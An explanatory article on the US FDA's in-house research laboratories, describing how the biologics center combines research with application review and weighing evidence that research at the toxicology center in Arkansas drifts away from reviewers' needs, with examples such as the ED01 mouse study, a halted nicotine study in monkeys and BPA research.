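# In-house research laboratories at the US Food and Drug Administration

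## What the FDA's laboratories are and what they do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the federal agency that decides whether new drugs, vaccines and many medical devices may be sold in the United States, and it oversees the safety of most food. Much of its work is reviewing what companies submit, but it also employs laboratory scientists, who test samples, prepare materials that other laboratories use to calibrate their measurements, build computer models and publish papers. In-house research is research that the agency's staff do in its own laboratories or on its own computers. Most of it is regulatory science, which produces the tests, standards and models for judging whether regulated products are safe, effective and well made.

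### How a product reaches a reviewer

Companies do most of the testing of new medical products. A company developing a drug starts with laboratory and animal studies. Before giving the drug to people, it files an investigational new drug application describing those results and the proposed trial. Clinical trials follow, often over several years, and the FDA monitors them to protect the volunteers and the integrity of the data. If the results are good enough, the company applies for permission to sell the drug.

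This second application is much larger and covers what the product is, how the company makes it, the animal studies, how the human body absorbs and clears the drug, and the clinical trials with their statistics. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the FDA noted that applicants must also identify the facilities that make the active ingredient, and that it will not approve an application without this information. Devices follow separate routes, and many device makers need only show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

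At the FDA, a team of scientists called reviewers evaluates each application and advises on whether the product may be tested or sold. The agency explained on its website in 2002 that physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review a company's data on a drug, and that the agency approves the drug if it works and its benefits outweigh its risks. "We don't actually test the drug when we review the company's data," it added. Manufacturers must still test their own drugs, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The FDA inspects the manufacturers' laboratories and those of outside testing firms.

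FDA reviewers work from data because the burden of proof lies with the company, and because repeating a clinical trial would take years and expose more patients to an unproven drug. Testing a sample in a laboratory cannot show whether a drug prevents strokes, but it can show whether that batch has the stated strength or contains something it should not. An approval covers every batch the company will make for years, so reviewers look hard at the manufacturing process and at the tests the company will run on its own output. The FDA calls this part of the job chemistry, manufacturing and controls review.

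The reviewer depends on the company's choice of test. If that test cannot detect a particular contaminant, the file will show no sign of it, and careful reading alone may not reveal the problem. Someone has to know enough about the chemistry or biology to suspect that the test is the wrong one.

Biologics, which are medicines made from or with living systems, are a partial exception to the rule that the agency sees only data. Government laboratories test some of them before licensing. Certain biologics are also subject to lot release, which means a manufacturer may not sell a batch until the government has cleared it.

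### Where the laboratories sit

The Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER), which regulates vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies, has the laboratories most closely tied to review. The FDA reports in *CBER's Research Scientists* that the center has about 450 research scientists, most of them in laboratories each led by one of 65 principal investigators. The majority are researcher-reviewers, who both do research and review applications. The three offices that review the products CBER regulates do bench research. A fourth office works on statistics and on safety reports about products already in use, and a compliance office runs the laboratory that tests batches.

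The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) regulates most drugs and, since 2003, most therapeutic proteins. Its Office of Pharmaceutical Quality Research has six divisions. The formal statement of that office's functions, the FDA's *Office of Pharmaceutical Quality Research* (2023), lists laboratory research, surveillance testing of drugs and a part in quality assessment, which is the review of whether a company can make its product consistently. An earlier CDER unit, described in the FDA's *Office of Testing and Research*, had laboratories in White Oak, Maryland, and St. Louis, Missouri, and supplied data for assessing generic-drug applications. CDER's laboratories have at times answered a reviewer's question directly. According to a 2007 FDA account, for example, basic laboratory tests at the agency encouraged companies to manufacture the pigment Prussian blue as a drug for people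 exposed to certain radioactive materials.

At the Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH), which regulates medical devices, laboratory scientists mostly advise reviewers. They work in the Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories, which runs about 150 projects in roughly 20 program areas, from orthopedic implants to machine learning, according to the FDA's *Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories*. In 2010, the FDA's *Science and Research (Medical Devices)* described the office as supplying laboratory data and consultations to the center's regulatory experts.

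The National Center for Toxicological Research (NCTR), in Jefferson, Arkansas, does not review applications. It was established in 1971 and has more than 100 laboratories on a million-square-foot campus, where researchers study how substances harm the body. It is connected to review through joint projects with other FDA centers. In November 2024, CDER was the collaborator on 65 percent of NCTR's active research protocols, CBER on 8 percent and CDRH on 3 percent, according to the FDA's *2024 Annual Report* for the center. It is not clear from these shares whether any reviewer later used the results.

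The budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes moving NCTR from the FDA to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where it would join a new National Center for Chemicals and Toxins. The *FY 2027 Budget in Brief* from HHS, the FDA's parent department, presents the new center as a way to fix "fragmented and reactive" work on chemical hazards.

The field laboratories analyze samples from around the country so that the agency can act against unsafe products. The FDA's *Field Science and Laboratories* names 15 of them under an older structure, with eight for human and animal food and seven for drugs, devices, tobacco, radiochemistry and forensic chemistry. In 2024 the FDA split the network, placing the food laboratories in a new Human Foods Program (*Statement of Organization, Functions, and Delegations of Authority*, 2024) and moving the medical-product laboratories to the Office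 of the Chief Scientist (*Office of the Chief Scientist Reorganization*). The FDA's *Operating Plan for FY 2026* allots about $212 million to field laboratory operations, including $152 million for human food and $32 million for human drugs.

Staff numbers should be treated with caution because the agency lost many people in 2025. In an April letter, members of Congress complained that the drug laboratory in San Juan had stopped work after layoff notices went out (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2025). CBS News later reported that officials had told scientists at drug laboratories in Puerto Rico and Detroit, and at food laboratories in Chicago and San Francisco, to expect their layoffs to be reversed. Despite the cuts, the FDA has opened its largest laboratory, a 162,000-square-foot building near Atlanta for more than 200 scientists, investigators and inspectors (WSB-TV, 2026). But the agency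 as a whole still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026).

The FDA's descriptions of its drug and device laboratories don't include a headcount. The closest official figure is the budgeted staff of each entire program, including inspectors, measured in full-time equivalents (one equals one person working full time for a year).

| Organization | Laboratory staff | Whole program, full-time equivalents | Do laboratory scientists review applications? |
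|---|---|---|---|
| CBER | About 450 research scientists | 1,730 in FY 2025; 1,549 in FY 2026 | Most do |
| CDER | No separate figure | 8,057 in FY 2025; 6,929 in FY 2026 | They take part in quality assessment |
| CDRH | No separate figure | 2,680 in FY 2025; 2,323 in FY 2026 | They mainly advise reviewers |
| NCTR | About 500 employees in 2024 | 199 in FY 2026 | No |
| Field laboratories | No separate figure | Spread across several programs | No, they test samples |

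The CBER count appears alongside output figures for 2023, so it probably predates the cuts. The two NCTR figures are hard to reconcile. A headcount can include fellows and part-time staff whom a budget table leaves out, so the gap may not all be lost jobs.

### Four kinds of work

The most familiar kind of laboratory work is testing products. A laboratory checks whether a sample meets its specification or contains something harmful. For example, FDA microbiologists screen leafy greens for Shiga toxin-producing *E. coli*, which has caused repeated outbreaks of illness. A positive screen is presumptive until the laboratory confirms it by isolating the strain. The FDA reported a confirmation rate of 50 percent for fiscal year 2025, against a target of 60 percent, and blamed a shortage of a specialized growth medium whose supplier had moved its facility.

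The FDA's laboratories also do the less visible work of making standards and methods that other laboratories depend on. A reference standard is a material with known properties that laboratories measure samples against so that their results agree. For example, influenza vaccine manufacturers measure the active ingredient in a new batch by comparing it with a reference for the same strain, and the strains change often. CBER prepares such references as part of a World Health Organization network, so that a stated dose is the same amount in different countries.

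Some laboratory groups build models that let reviewers estimate quantities no trial has measured. NCTR's work includes physiologically based pharmacokinetic modeling, which represents the body as a set of organs connected by the bloodstream. For each organ, the model calculates the rate at which the drug enters (blood flow multiplied by the concentration in arriving blood) and the rate at which it leaves (blood flow multiplied by the concentration in departing blood). The difference is the rate at which the drug builds up in that organ. Organs such as the liver and kidneys have an extra term for the drug they remove. If a modeler replaces an adult's organ sizes and blood flows with a child's and adjusts the removal terms for age, the same equations estimate the child's exposure. The estimate's accuracy depends on the measurements behind those inputs, so this modeling still needs laboratory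 work.

The last kind of research keeps staff current, and its value lies largely in the expertise the scientists gain. Researchers in CBER's vaccines office study, among other things, bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, as possible treatments. If a company applies to test such a treatment in patients, the agency has someone who has handled these viruses and has some idea of how a preparation can go wrong, even if nobody ever cites the experiments in a decision. The device laboratories have had a similar task. In 2009 the FDA's *Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories* listed investigations of emerging technologies and technical training for the center's staff among the office's functions.

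Testing, standards and modeling produce things an outsider can inspect, such as results, vials of reference material and equations, but keeping staff current produces much less. The FDA states in *Science & Research (Biologics)* that its researcher-reviewers are "on top of new developments" in their fields and review submissions efficiently because they do research. This is the center's description of itself, and it doesn't compare these staff with reviewers who have no laboratory.

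### Where the arrangement came from

The federal government combined laboratory work with the regulation of biologics long before the FDA took over that responsibility. Congress passed the Biologics Control Act in 1902, after children died from diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus. The act required makers of serums, vaccines and similar products to hold a federal license. The Hygienic Laboratory, the research laboratory of the federal public health service, did much of the scientific work, so working bacteriologists set the standards for these products. That laboratory grew into the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research organization. Biologics regulation stayed there, eventually in the Division of Biologics Standards, until the government transferred it to the FDA in 1972.

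CBER descends from that division. The FDA says that the researcher-reviewer model has been a foundation of the center's work for over 75 years, which dates it to the NIH period. This history helps explain why the biologics center combines research and review more thoroughly than the rest of the agency does. It does not settle whether combining them is a good idea, because conditions have changed since 1902, when few people outside a handful of laboratories knew how to test an antitoxin. The companies that file applications today have large research staffs, and they may change their methods faster than a government laboratory can replace its equipment.

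The dispute is therefore about whether the research helps FDA staff review companies' submissions. Its defenders say it keeps reviewers technically current, so that they notice when a company has chosen the wrong test. Critics see a risk that the research will drift away from the products under review or the methods industry now uses. Which view fits a project can depend on what companies submit. Years of work on bacteriophages are good preparation if companies bring bacteriophage treatments to the FDA, but if few ever do, the agency has spent a reviewer's time on a subject that reviewers seldom need.

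## The case for reviewers who also run laboratories

CBER argues that reviewers who use manufacturing and testing methods in their own laboratories will be better at judging a company's methods. Reviewers rely on those methods even more than usual for CBER's products, because no single test fully describes a complex mixture such as a vaccine or a dose of living cells, whereas a chemist can verify the structure of an ordinary drug. Manufacturers also often cannot sterilize the finished product, because anything harsh enough to kill a contaminating virus would ruin the product too. In the FDA's *Strategic Plan for Regulatory Science and Research* (2012), the center claimed that its researcher-reviewers help to identify safety and efficacy problems that "might not be obvious to the manufacturer."

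This is a bigger claim than saying that a regulator should have laboratory scientists to consult, as the device center does.

### How one person does both jobs

Each principal investigator at CBER supervises staff scientists, technicians and temporary research fellows. Two of the center's research managers described the laboratories in presentations that are undated but cite the center's goals for 2021 to 2025. Merkel's *Overview of CBER Research* listed 31 principal investigators in the vaccines office, nearly half of the center's total. Elkins's *Overview of CBER Research and Site Visits* put the center's research staff at about 425, slightly below the 450 given earlier. Both presentations described 450,000 square feet of space with about 150 laboratories.

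Researcher-reviewers made up only about 20 percent of CBER's staff in 2016, according to Wilson's *Visioning CBER Research in 2025* (2016). The center also employs full-time reviewers, who do the same review work but don't run laboratories. How researcher-reviewers divide their week between research and review seems to depend on how many applications are waiting. In its *Review of the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) Research Programs* (2017), the FDA Science Board, a panel of outside scientific advisers, urged the center to consider setting aside some "protected time" for research. This suggests that the center had no general rule for doing so.

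When an application arrives, the researcher-reviewer joins a team that includes a clinician, a toxicologist, a statistician and a project manager, and takes on the chemistry, manufacturing and controls review. For a gene therapy that uses a modified virus, called a vector, to carry a gene into a patient's cells, the researcher-reviewer first looks at the evidence that the idea works. They next examine how the company grows and purifies the virus and in what kind of facility. They then review the quality-control tests, including how the company counts the virus particles in a dose and checks that no other virus has got in. They also review the laboratory tests that the company will run on patients' samples during the trial. The FDA's *Content and Review of Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Control (CMC) Information* (2008) gives instructions for this part of a gene therapy application to both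 companies and the agency's own reviewers.

Researcher-reviewers propose their own research projects, within limits that managers set. Each office has an associate director for research, who draws up priorities from the products already under review, the views of reviewers and advisory committees, and news from scientific meetings. The priorities are also supposed to reflect products that companies are developing but have not yet submitted. CBER calls this horizon scanning. Every principal investigator files an annual report that covers each project's aims, its results from the past year, its plans for the next, and its staff and funding. Office and division directors use these reports when they allocate funds.

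Most laboratories start with a share of the money Congress appropriates. Their scientists can also compete for special FDA funds, and some win outside grants. The Science Board reported that the blood office brought in more than $19 million from outside over about five years and published 296 peer-reviewed papers. The vaccines office has had support from the Department of Defense, NIH and the Gates Foundation. Such grants add to the budget, but they also give the funders some influence over what the laboratories study.

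Every four years a panel of outside scientists evaluates each laboratory unit. The principal investigators send in a written account of their progress and plans, and the panel then spends a day or two hearing presentations and interviewing staff. It comments on the quality and relevance of the science, productivity, future plans, and how well the investigator runs the laboratory and trains younger scientists. An FDA advisory committee can accept the panel's report, amend it or send it back. For example, the committee for cell and gene therapies had the research program of the Gene Transfer and Immunogenicity Branch on its agenda when it met by web conference in March 2022 (FDA, *71st Cellular, Tissue and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee (CTGTAC) Meeting*, 2022). Oh (2022) introduced the program in *Overview of Research Programs*. Managers use the final reports to judge individual scientists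 and decide where to put resources.

### From a laboratory finding to an applicant

CBER's work on adenovirus, a common cold virus that researchers have adapted as a vector, suggests how a laboratory result might reach an applicant. Kusinitz, Braunstein and Wilson (2017), in *Advancing Public Health Using Regulatory Science to Enhance Development and Regulation*, described the experiments on behalf of the center, where all three worked. Adenovirus vectors had performed poorly in trials because too few reached their target cells. CBER scientists found that one type, adenovirus 5, binds to factor X, a clotting protein in the blood. Factor X shields the vector from antibodies and from complement, a set of blood proteins that attack microbes. Vectors that could not bind factor X infected far fewer cells in the liver and lungs. The scientists then replaced the natural shield with a synthetic polymer,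 polyethylene glycol, and the vector delivered its gene more effectively in mice.

If a company applies to test an adenovirus vector with an altered surface, a reviewer who knows these experiments has good reason to ask whether factor X still binds to the vector and whether the company has measured how much of it survives in the blood. However, the published account reports no experiments beyond mice and does not mention any application in which a reviewer asked such questions.

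The link to written guidance is clearer for therapeutic proteins, which can provoke the immune system into making antibodies against the drug. CBER and CDER jointly wrote guidance on how companies should assess this risk, and Kusinitz and colleagues report that it drew on CBER's laboratory studies as well as on clinical trials and reports of side effects. CBER scientists continued this work by studying vatreptacog alfa, an engineered version of a clotting drug that doctors had used for two decades without reports of such antibodies. Vatreptacog alfa differed from the original by three small changes, and its development ended because it triggered antibodies in a late-stage trial.

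The scientists suspected HLA proteins, which display fragments of other proteins to immune cells and vary from person to person. All 11 patients who had antibodies to the altered fragments carried an HLA protein that bound strongly to one of them, but so did 44 percent of the patients who had no antibodies. HLA type could help identify patients at risk, but a doctor who relied on it alone would also turn away many patients who could take the drug safely. These results give reviewers a reason to ask early whether a company has checked its changes against common HLA types.

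CBER's most direct example is in a few lines of background material attached to the Science Board's 2017 review. CBER scientists had engineered cells to carry human toll-like receptors, which immune cells use to recognize pieces of microbes. They used these cells to find a contaminant, flagellin, in a product that a company was testing in people. Flagellin is a protein from the tail of the bacterium *E. coli*. The scientists concluded that it had probably caused a death and other serious reactions in the trial. CBER notified the company, which changed its manufacturing process to remove the flagellin.

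The standard test for bacterial residue detects endotoxin, which comes from the outer membrane of certain bacteria, so a product can pass it and still contain flagellin. This may well be an example of the problem described earlier, in which a company's own tests cannot detect what is wrong. But CBER found the contaminant after patients had been harmed, and apparently nobody had foreseen it when the trial began. A government laboratory whose staff never reviewed an application could have run the same test. The episode is therefore good evidence that the FDA needs access to laboratories, but weaker evidence that their staff should also review applications.

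### Why bench work might make a better reviewer

Part of CBER's case is that laboratory work gives reviewers knowledge that is hard to get from a written protocol. For example, some companies are developing live bacteria as treatments and have to show that a batch contains no harmful microbes. The obvious method is to put a sample on a growth medium and see what appears, but the therapeutic bacteria grow too and can hide a contaminant or crowd it out. CBER scientists solved this by adding bacteriophages that kill only the therapeutic strain, so anything else can still grow. A reviewer who has struggled with this test will know to question a clean result. The example also partly answers the concern about spending years on bacteriophages, because that knowledge helped with a product that was not a bacteriophage treatment.

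The difficulty is greater with stem cells, because nobody knows which measurable properties predict whether they will help a patient. Seven CBER principal investigators have worked together to compare ways of characterizing one type of stem cell. In one experiment, the shape of the cells after three days predicted with more than 90 percent accuracy the result of a 35-day test of their ability to form bone mineral. Reviewers who have done this sort of work should have a better sense of how far to trust a company's quick test, although even the 35-day test is only a laboratory stand-in for what happens in a patient.

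Another argument for the laboratories is that they help the FDA recruit scientists. The Science Board pointed out that companies pay much more than the FDA and that universities offer more interesting intellectual problems, so the chance to do research is one of the few attractions the agency can offer. CBER told the board about at least six principal investigators it had appointed in 2014 and 2015, four of whom came from universities. Their subjects included norovirus vaccines, gene editing in stem cells, and T cells modified to attack cancer. These appointments show that the laboratories attract scientists. To show that the laboratories also keep them, CBER would need to compare how long researcher-reviewers and full-time reviewers stay.

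CBER also expects the arrangement to give it early warning of new problems. Reviewers see confidential applications from many companies, so they may notice that several companies have the same problem when each believes it is the only one. The FDA says that some of these issues "become fuel for CBER research." CBER can then publish the results in a journal, where every company can read them, without revealing confidential information.

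A varied set of laboratories can also help in an emergency. In 2013, when H7N9 influenza appeared in China, CBER needed sheep antiserum to test the potency of new vaccines, but its usual way of making the serum gave poor results. Its scientists had already developed another technique, with no way of knowing they would need it for H7N9. This technique displays the viral protein on a harmless particle, and it produced a much better serum.

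The final argument is that research experience gives reviewers credibility with applicants. In 1996 the agency asked a subcommittee of the FDA Science Board to examine research across all its centers. The subcommittee argued that staff with research experience can deal with industry scientists as "respected, knowledgeable and impartial colleagues." Some support for this comes from an applicant, the gene therapy researcher French Anderson. In 2002, when the FDA was preparing to move therapeutic proteins from CBER to CDER, he called the breakup of CBER shortsighted and irresponsible, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Faces New Leadership and Major Changes*. He admitted that the agency was often difficult to work with but thought that many of CBER's demands were important. However, he is only one applicant, and he was speaking at a CBER symposium.

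Outside evaluators have praised the model. The Science Board called it "extraordinarily effective" in 2017. McKinsey, a consulting firm that CBER hired in 2015 to examine its research management, listed as one of the center's strengths that the model improves both review and research. Neither judgment was based on measurement. McKinsey relied on interviews, mostly with CBER's own people. The board's subcommittee included outside scientists from Amgen, GlaxoSmithKline and Celgene, but it worked from teleconferences, briefing papers and a one-day visit for which CBER had promised "specific examples of impactful research."

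CBER's full-time reviewers and researcher-reviewers do the same kind of review, so a better test would be to compare how many manufacturing problems each group catches, or how often a company has to correct something that a reviewer in each group missed. Neither McKinsey nor the board attempted this comparison, which would be difficult because managers probably give the most novel products to the researcher-reviewers.

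### Who decides what the laboratories study

Scientists who choose their own projects may choose what interests them over what the agency needs. The 1996 subcommittee found FDA research "uneven in quality, mission-relevance and efficiency" and thought the agency generally managed its science poorly. It based these judgments on interviews, documents and nearly 100 letters from staff, without visiting laboratories, and it warned that individual centers might be exceptions. It still unanimously considered in-house research essential, and it proposed a chief scientist with authority over all of the research to improve how the agency managed it.

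McKinsey found similar problems at CBER almost 20 years later. It identified weaknesses in how the center set research priorities and oversaw projects, in the timing and tracking of budgets, and in the data available to managers. It also found that offices could talk to each other more and that the center's leaders could be more involved.

CBER responded by setting up a Regulatory Science Council to oversee research across the center and a Resource Committee to recommend how to divide money and staff. As Wilson described the new system, the center sets broad research goals every five years. Each office then adopts three to six goals of its own and six to 20 narrower objectives, which it updates every year. Researchers have to state which objectives each project serves. Scientists from CBER and other FDA centers review all new projects and a quarter of the existing ones each year, ranking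 them high, medium or low.

Those rankings are advisory. CBER also introduced a portfolio review, in which offices assess one another's programs and ask, among other things, whether the center can contribute something unique. It planned to review every project this way in fiscal year 2017.

These changes make it easier for managers to see what the laboratories are doing, but it is harder to tell whether they change the work itself. One of the center's goals in 2016 was to "advance the scientific basis for regulation," and most investigators could fit almost any biologics project under that. A better test would be whether managers ever stop a project because it no longer matches the products coming in for review, but Wilson gave no figures on this.

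The Science Board's review a year later suggests that the new system had not yet solved the problem. The board still found it unclear how CBER set priorities across the center, since most decisions seemed to come from individual branches and offices. It asked for a center-wide process to identify gaps in expertise and named some itself, including CBER's research on adeno-associated virus, a vector that was becoming important in gene therapy. The board also wanted better standards for counting particles in vector preparations and better tests of whether gene editing damages DNA.

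Despite its name, adeno-associated virus is a different virus from adenovirus. The vector research that Kusinitz and colleagues chose to present that same year was on adenovirus 5, the first type that scientists had used in gene therapy trials. This is what one would expect if established laboratories continued with the systems they knew while companies moved on to others. It doesn't mean that CBER was ignoring the newer vector, and the board praised CBER's virology in general.

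In *Improving the basis for FDA CBER identification of adverse effects*, the FDA Science Board also recommended that outside scientists help CBER develop and evaluate its genomics projects, to bring the work closer to the state of the art. It added that the agency as a whole needed more computing power and more staff to analyze genomic data.

Defenders of investigator-led research can point to projects that no manager would have chosen by looking at pending applications. Whooping cough cases in the United States rose after the country switched to a newer vaccine with fewer side effects in 1997, reaching nearly 50,000 in 2012. CBER scientists developed a way to study the disease in baboons and found that the newer vaccine prevented illness, but vaccinated animals could still become infected and pass on the bacterium. Animals given the older type of vaccine, which is still used abroad, cleared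 the bacterium from their noses and throats faster. A company selling the newer vaccine would have had little reason to pay for that experiment. The work is easier to defend as public health research than as training for reviewers, but a reviewer who had done it would know to ask whether the next vaccine stops transmission.

Laboratory experience could also make reviewers too attached to the methods they know. In its comments on the vaccines office, the Science Board warned that requiring investigators to be able to carry out a test themselves "should not limit consideration of novel techniques being proposed from outside." The board thought FDA scientists could adopt such a technique if it was useful to them but should not have to. The warning was brief and gave no example of a company that had run into trouble. If this bias exists, it is a direct result of having reviewers run laboratories,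 because reviewers without a laboratory have no preferred method of their own to defend.

CBER has since acted on the request for better planning. The 2012 plan had left horizon scanning mainly to each office, but Elkins listed it as an exercise that the center and its offices carry out every four years with the Regulatory Science Council. Gene therapy can change a lot in four years, so CBER still relies heavily on what its scientists notice between exercises.

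### When reviews crowd out research

The model's weak point may be that researcher-reviewers have too little time for research. Applications keep arriving even when an experiment is at a delicate stage, and an outbreak can take people away from their laboratories for months. The Science Board expected research, conferences and peer review to be among the first activities to suffer when researcher-reviewers had too much work. It also warned that emergencies could leave some programs understaffed for long periods. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CBER closed its laboratories to all but essential work and brought staff back in stages.

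The board proposed protected research time, money for conference travel, and possibly sabbaticals in university laboratories. Neither Elkins nor Merkel mentioned protected time in their later presentations, so it is unclear whether CBER ever introduced it. Merkel asked visiting evaluators to consider a scientist's review assignments when judging productivity, because "CBER researchers are regulators too." This is fair to the scientists, but it means a laboratory can do well in its evaluation while its head spends less and less time there, even though recent bench experience is supposed to set these reviewers apart.

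## The case that a regulator's research drifts

A critic looking for drift in the FDA's research would start with NCTR in Arkansas. Its scientists can give all their time to research, but they never review applications, so they depend on other people to tell them what reviewers need. Researcher-reviewers at CBER, by contrast, still read applications even when their laboratories produce little research.

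The critic's argument can hold even if NCTR's science is good, because a careful, widely cited study can still answer a question that no reviewer is asking. Research can also drift without anyone making an obviously bad decision. A team finishes one long experiment, sees an interesting unanswered question and proposes another experiment. After 20 years of such reasonable choices, the work may have little to do with the submissions that reviewers are evaluating.

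### A toxicology center on a weapons site

In 1971 the government turned part of Pine Bluff Arsenal, an Army site in Arkansas, into NCTR, a toxicology center. The arsenal had produced biological weapons until President Nixon ended the American program, which left its specialized laboratory buildings unused. The choice of location had little to do with drug review.

The new center's main task was to find out what small amounts of a chemical do to people over a lifetime. Toxicologists usually give animals much larger doses than people would receive, because a small risk doesn't show up in a small group of animals. They then estimate the risk at the low dose, and the estimate depends on how they assume risk changes with dose. If risk falls in proportion to dose, a chemical that causes tumors in 1 percent of animals at some dose will cause them in one in a million at a dose 10,000 times smaller.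 If there is a threshold below which the chemical does nothing, the risk at that smaller dose may be zero.

NCTR tried to observe more of the curve directly. Its best-known early experiment was the ED01 study, named for the effective dose that produces tumors in 1 percent of animals. Some arithmetic shows why it had to be enormous. Suppose that a share *p* of unexposed mice develop a tumor and a share *q* of exposed mice do. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of mice needed in each group is roughly:

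n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

If *p* is 2 percent and *q* is 3 percent, each group needs about 3,800 mice. An ordinary cancer study uses about 50 animals of each sex per dose.

The center used tens of thousands of female mice. It fed groups of them different doses of 2-acetylaminofluorene, a chemical already known to cause cancer, and kept a control group on untreated food. The researchers killed and examined some mice at set times and followed others into old age. They also took some mice off the chemical partway through to see whether tumors would still appear.

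Liver tumors rose almost in proportion to dose, with no clear sign of a safe level, and most appeared late in life. Bladder tumors stayed close to the control rate at the lower doses and then rose steeply. Stopping the chemical also reduced bladder tumors much more than liver tumors. The results for one chemical in one strain of mouse therefore gave some support to both assumptions about low doses.

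Toxicologists argued over these results for years, and the Society of Toxicology formed a task force to reanalyze them. Federal regulators followed the debate but continued to assume a straight-line relation between dose and risk for most cancer-causing chemicals. The study could not have settled the matter for them, because they often worry about risks near one in a million. By the same formula, detecting an extra risk that small on top of a 2 percent background would take about 300 billion mice in each group.

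The ED01 study is therefore mixed evidence for drift. It addressed one of the hardest problems regulators had, and no company would have paid for it. But because no company was trying to sell 2-acetylaminofluorene, the FDA had no application to decide using the result, and it is hard to identify a later decision that depended on it.

### How a research center loses touch

The simplest cause of drift is that studies often take longer than reviews. A rodent cancer study requires months of preparation, about two years of dosing, and then many more months for pathologists to examine the tissues. A reviewer usually has to give an answer within months. By the time the study is finished, the company may have dropped or changed the product, or the FDA may have decided without the data. This pushes a center like NCTR toward general questions that will still matter in five years, which are less likely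 to be the ones holding up a particular review.

Distance makes it harder for NCTR's scientists to notice when a research question is out of date. They don't review companies' confidential files, so they mostly learn of new problems from colleagues or from the literature, which lags behind what companies are doing. The center is also formally separate from the product centers. The FDA's *National Center for Toxicological Research Organization Chart* (2023) shows that it reports to the Office of the Chief Scientist, so the head of CDER can ask for a study but cannot order one. The FDA's fact sheet *National Center for Toxicological Research (NCTR)* lists a Maryland telephone number for the center's associate director for regulatory activities. Having one person near headquarters is some protection, but not much for a center with hundreds of staff.

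Publishing can also pull research away from what FDA reviewers need. Journal editors prefer new mechanisms and techniques, while an FDA reviewer may get more use from a dull result, such as confirmation that an old test still works on a slightly different product. If managers judge scientists mainly by their papers, scientists will reasonably choose projects that produce them. CBER's laboratories face this pressure too, but their researcher-reviewers also have review duties, which journals can't reward. NCTR's scientists don't have those duties.

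The center has also invested in animal research. The fact sheet lists more than 75 laboratories accredited by AAALAC, a body that inspects animal research programs, and a facility for inhalation studies. A center with animal rooms, pathologists and decades of data on untreated rodents can run another rodent study more easily than it can start over with human cells on a chip. The old data are valuable because they show how often tumors appear without any chemical, but they also give the center a reason to keep asking questions it can study in rodents.

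A research center can also keep its political support without being much use to reviewers. In *Federal Cuts Hit Home*, a commentary defending NCTR, Barnhouse called the center an "important economic driver for Arkansas" and estimated that it generates $197 million a year in economic activity. He runs the Arkansas Research Alliance, which manages the state's relationship with the center. He got that figure by multiplying NCTR's $77 million budget by an estimate of the return on NIH research funding. Even if the result is right, Arkansas would get much the same economic benefit from studies that reviewers never read.

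These are reasons to expect drift at NCTR, but they don't prove it has happened, and most would apply to any research institute with expensive equipment. Measuring drift would require sampling NCTR's finished studies and counting how many changed a review, a guidance document or a safety warning.

### The nicotine study

The most public attack on NCTR's work concerned an experiment on squirrel monkeys. Researchers fitted the monkeys with tubes that delivered nicotine into the blood when the animals pressed a lever. They compared younger and older monkeys to learn how much nicotine it takes to start an addiction, especially in adolescents.

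The White Coat Waste Project, which campaigns against government-funded animal experiments, obtained records of the study and publicized it. The primatologist Jane Goodall wrote to the agency urging it to end the study. The critics argued that the experiment was cruel, and that it was pointless because scientists already knew a great deal about nicotine addiction from people who smoke.

Several of the monkeys died. Scott Gottlieb, the FDA commissioner during part of the first Trump administration, suspended the study and sent primate specialists to Arkansas to examine how the center was treating the animals. He then ended the study because it had not met the agency's standards for animal welfare. The FDA sent the surviving monkeys to a sanctuary and set up a council to oversee its animal research.

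The FDA's finding was about the care of the animals, not about whether NCTR's research had drifted. The research question was close to a decision the FDA was considering at the time, whether to make companies cut the nicotine in cigarettes to a level that would not cause addiction. To set that limit, regulators need to know what the level is, and nobody can ethically find out by giving nicotine to teenagers who don't smoke.

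The critics have a better case on method. Even a well-run study would have left the FDA to work out how far the behavior of monkeys pressing levers applies to a 15-year-old buying cigarettes. The episode also suggests that people at headquarters knew too little about the work in Arkansas, since outside campaigners brought the study to the commissioner's attention. Distance probably made this failure of supervision more likely.

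### Work that nobody else would do

NCTR's defenders say its separation from review is deliberate. Barnhouse argued that because the center has no regulatory mission of its own, it can work on what the FDA will need later, while the product centers handle immediate needs. On this view, a long study that matches no current application may address a future need.

The center also works a lot with product reviewers. CDER takes part in nearly two-thirds of its active protocols, which would be surprising if the center had lost touch completely. But a joint protocol may begin with a request from reviewers, or with an NCTR scientist who has an idea and needs a partner. The second kind is more open to drift, and the figure does not separate the two.

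Some of the center's products clearly fit a reviewer's job. One is AskFDALabel, which uses language models to find information in drug labels, a task Barnhouse described as difficult and labor-intensive by ordinary methods. NCTR has also led studies of whether laboratories agree when they measure gene activity, which matters if companies are going to submit such data. Barnhouse also credited the center with a major part in the FDA's response when Chinese suppliers adulterated ingredients for pet food and infant formula. The FDA needed toxicologists at short notice, and it had them because it had been paying for them before the emergency.

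Long animal studies are easiest to defend when no company has a reason to run them. Arsenic in rice, for example, is a contaminant that no company submits for approval, and NCTR has built models to estimate its hazard. Drugs taken in pregnancy raise a similar problem, because companies usually keep pregnant women out of trials and so learn little about the effects on a fetus. According to Barnhouse, in 2018 Congress set up a virtual center for perinatal health, which NCTR coordinates. Its projects include a model to predict whether a drug will harm the fetal heart, and work on how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, affects the developing nervous system.

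NCTR has also run studies for the National Toxicology Program, a federal program that tests chemicals of public concern. One of the largest was on bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers use in some food packaging. NCTR dosed rats from before birth, some of them for two years, and university scientists studied tissues from animals in the same experiment. Many companies sell or use BPA, so a company that funded such a study would have paid for it alone while its competitors shared the benefit, and a bad result would have hurt them all.

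The FDA cited the study's main results to support its position that BPA was safe in the uses it had authorized, but several of the university scientists thought the combined data showed harm at low doses. The dispute was over how to interpret the study, and a critic can't easily call it irrelevant when the FDA relied on it to defend a decision. The BPA work is better evidence against drift than ED01, although it concerned a chemical in food packaging and was of little use to someone reviewing a new drug.

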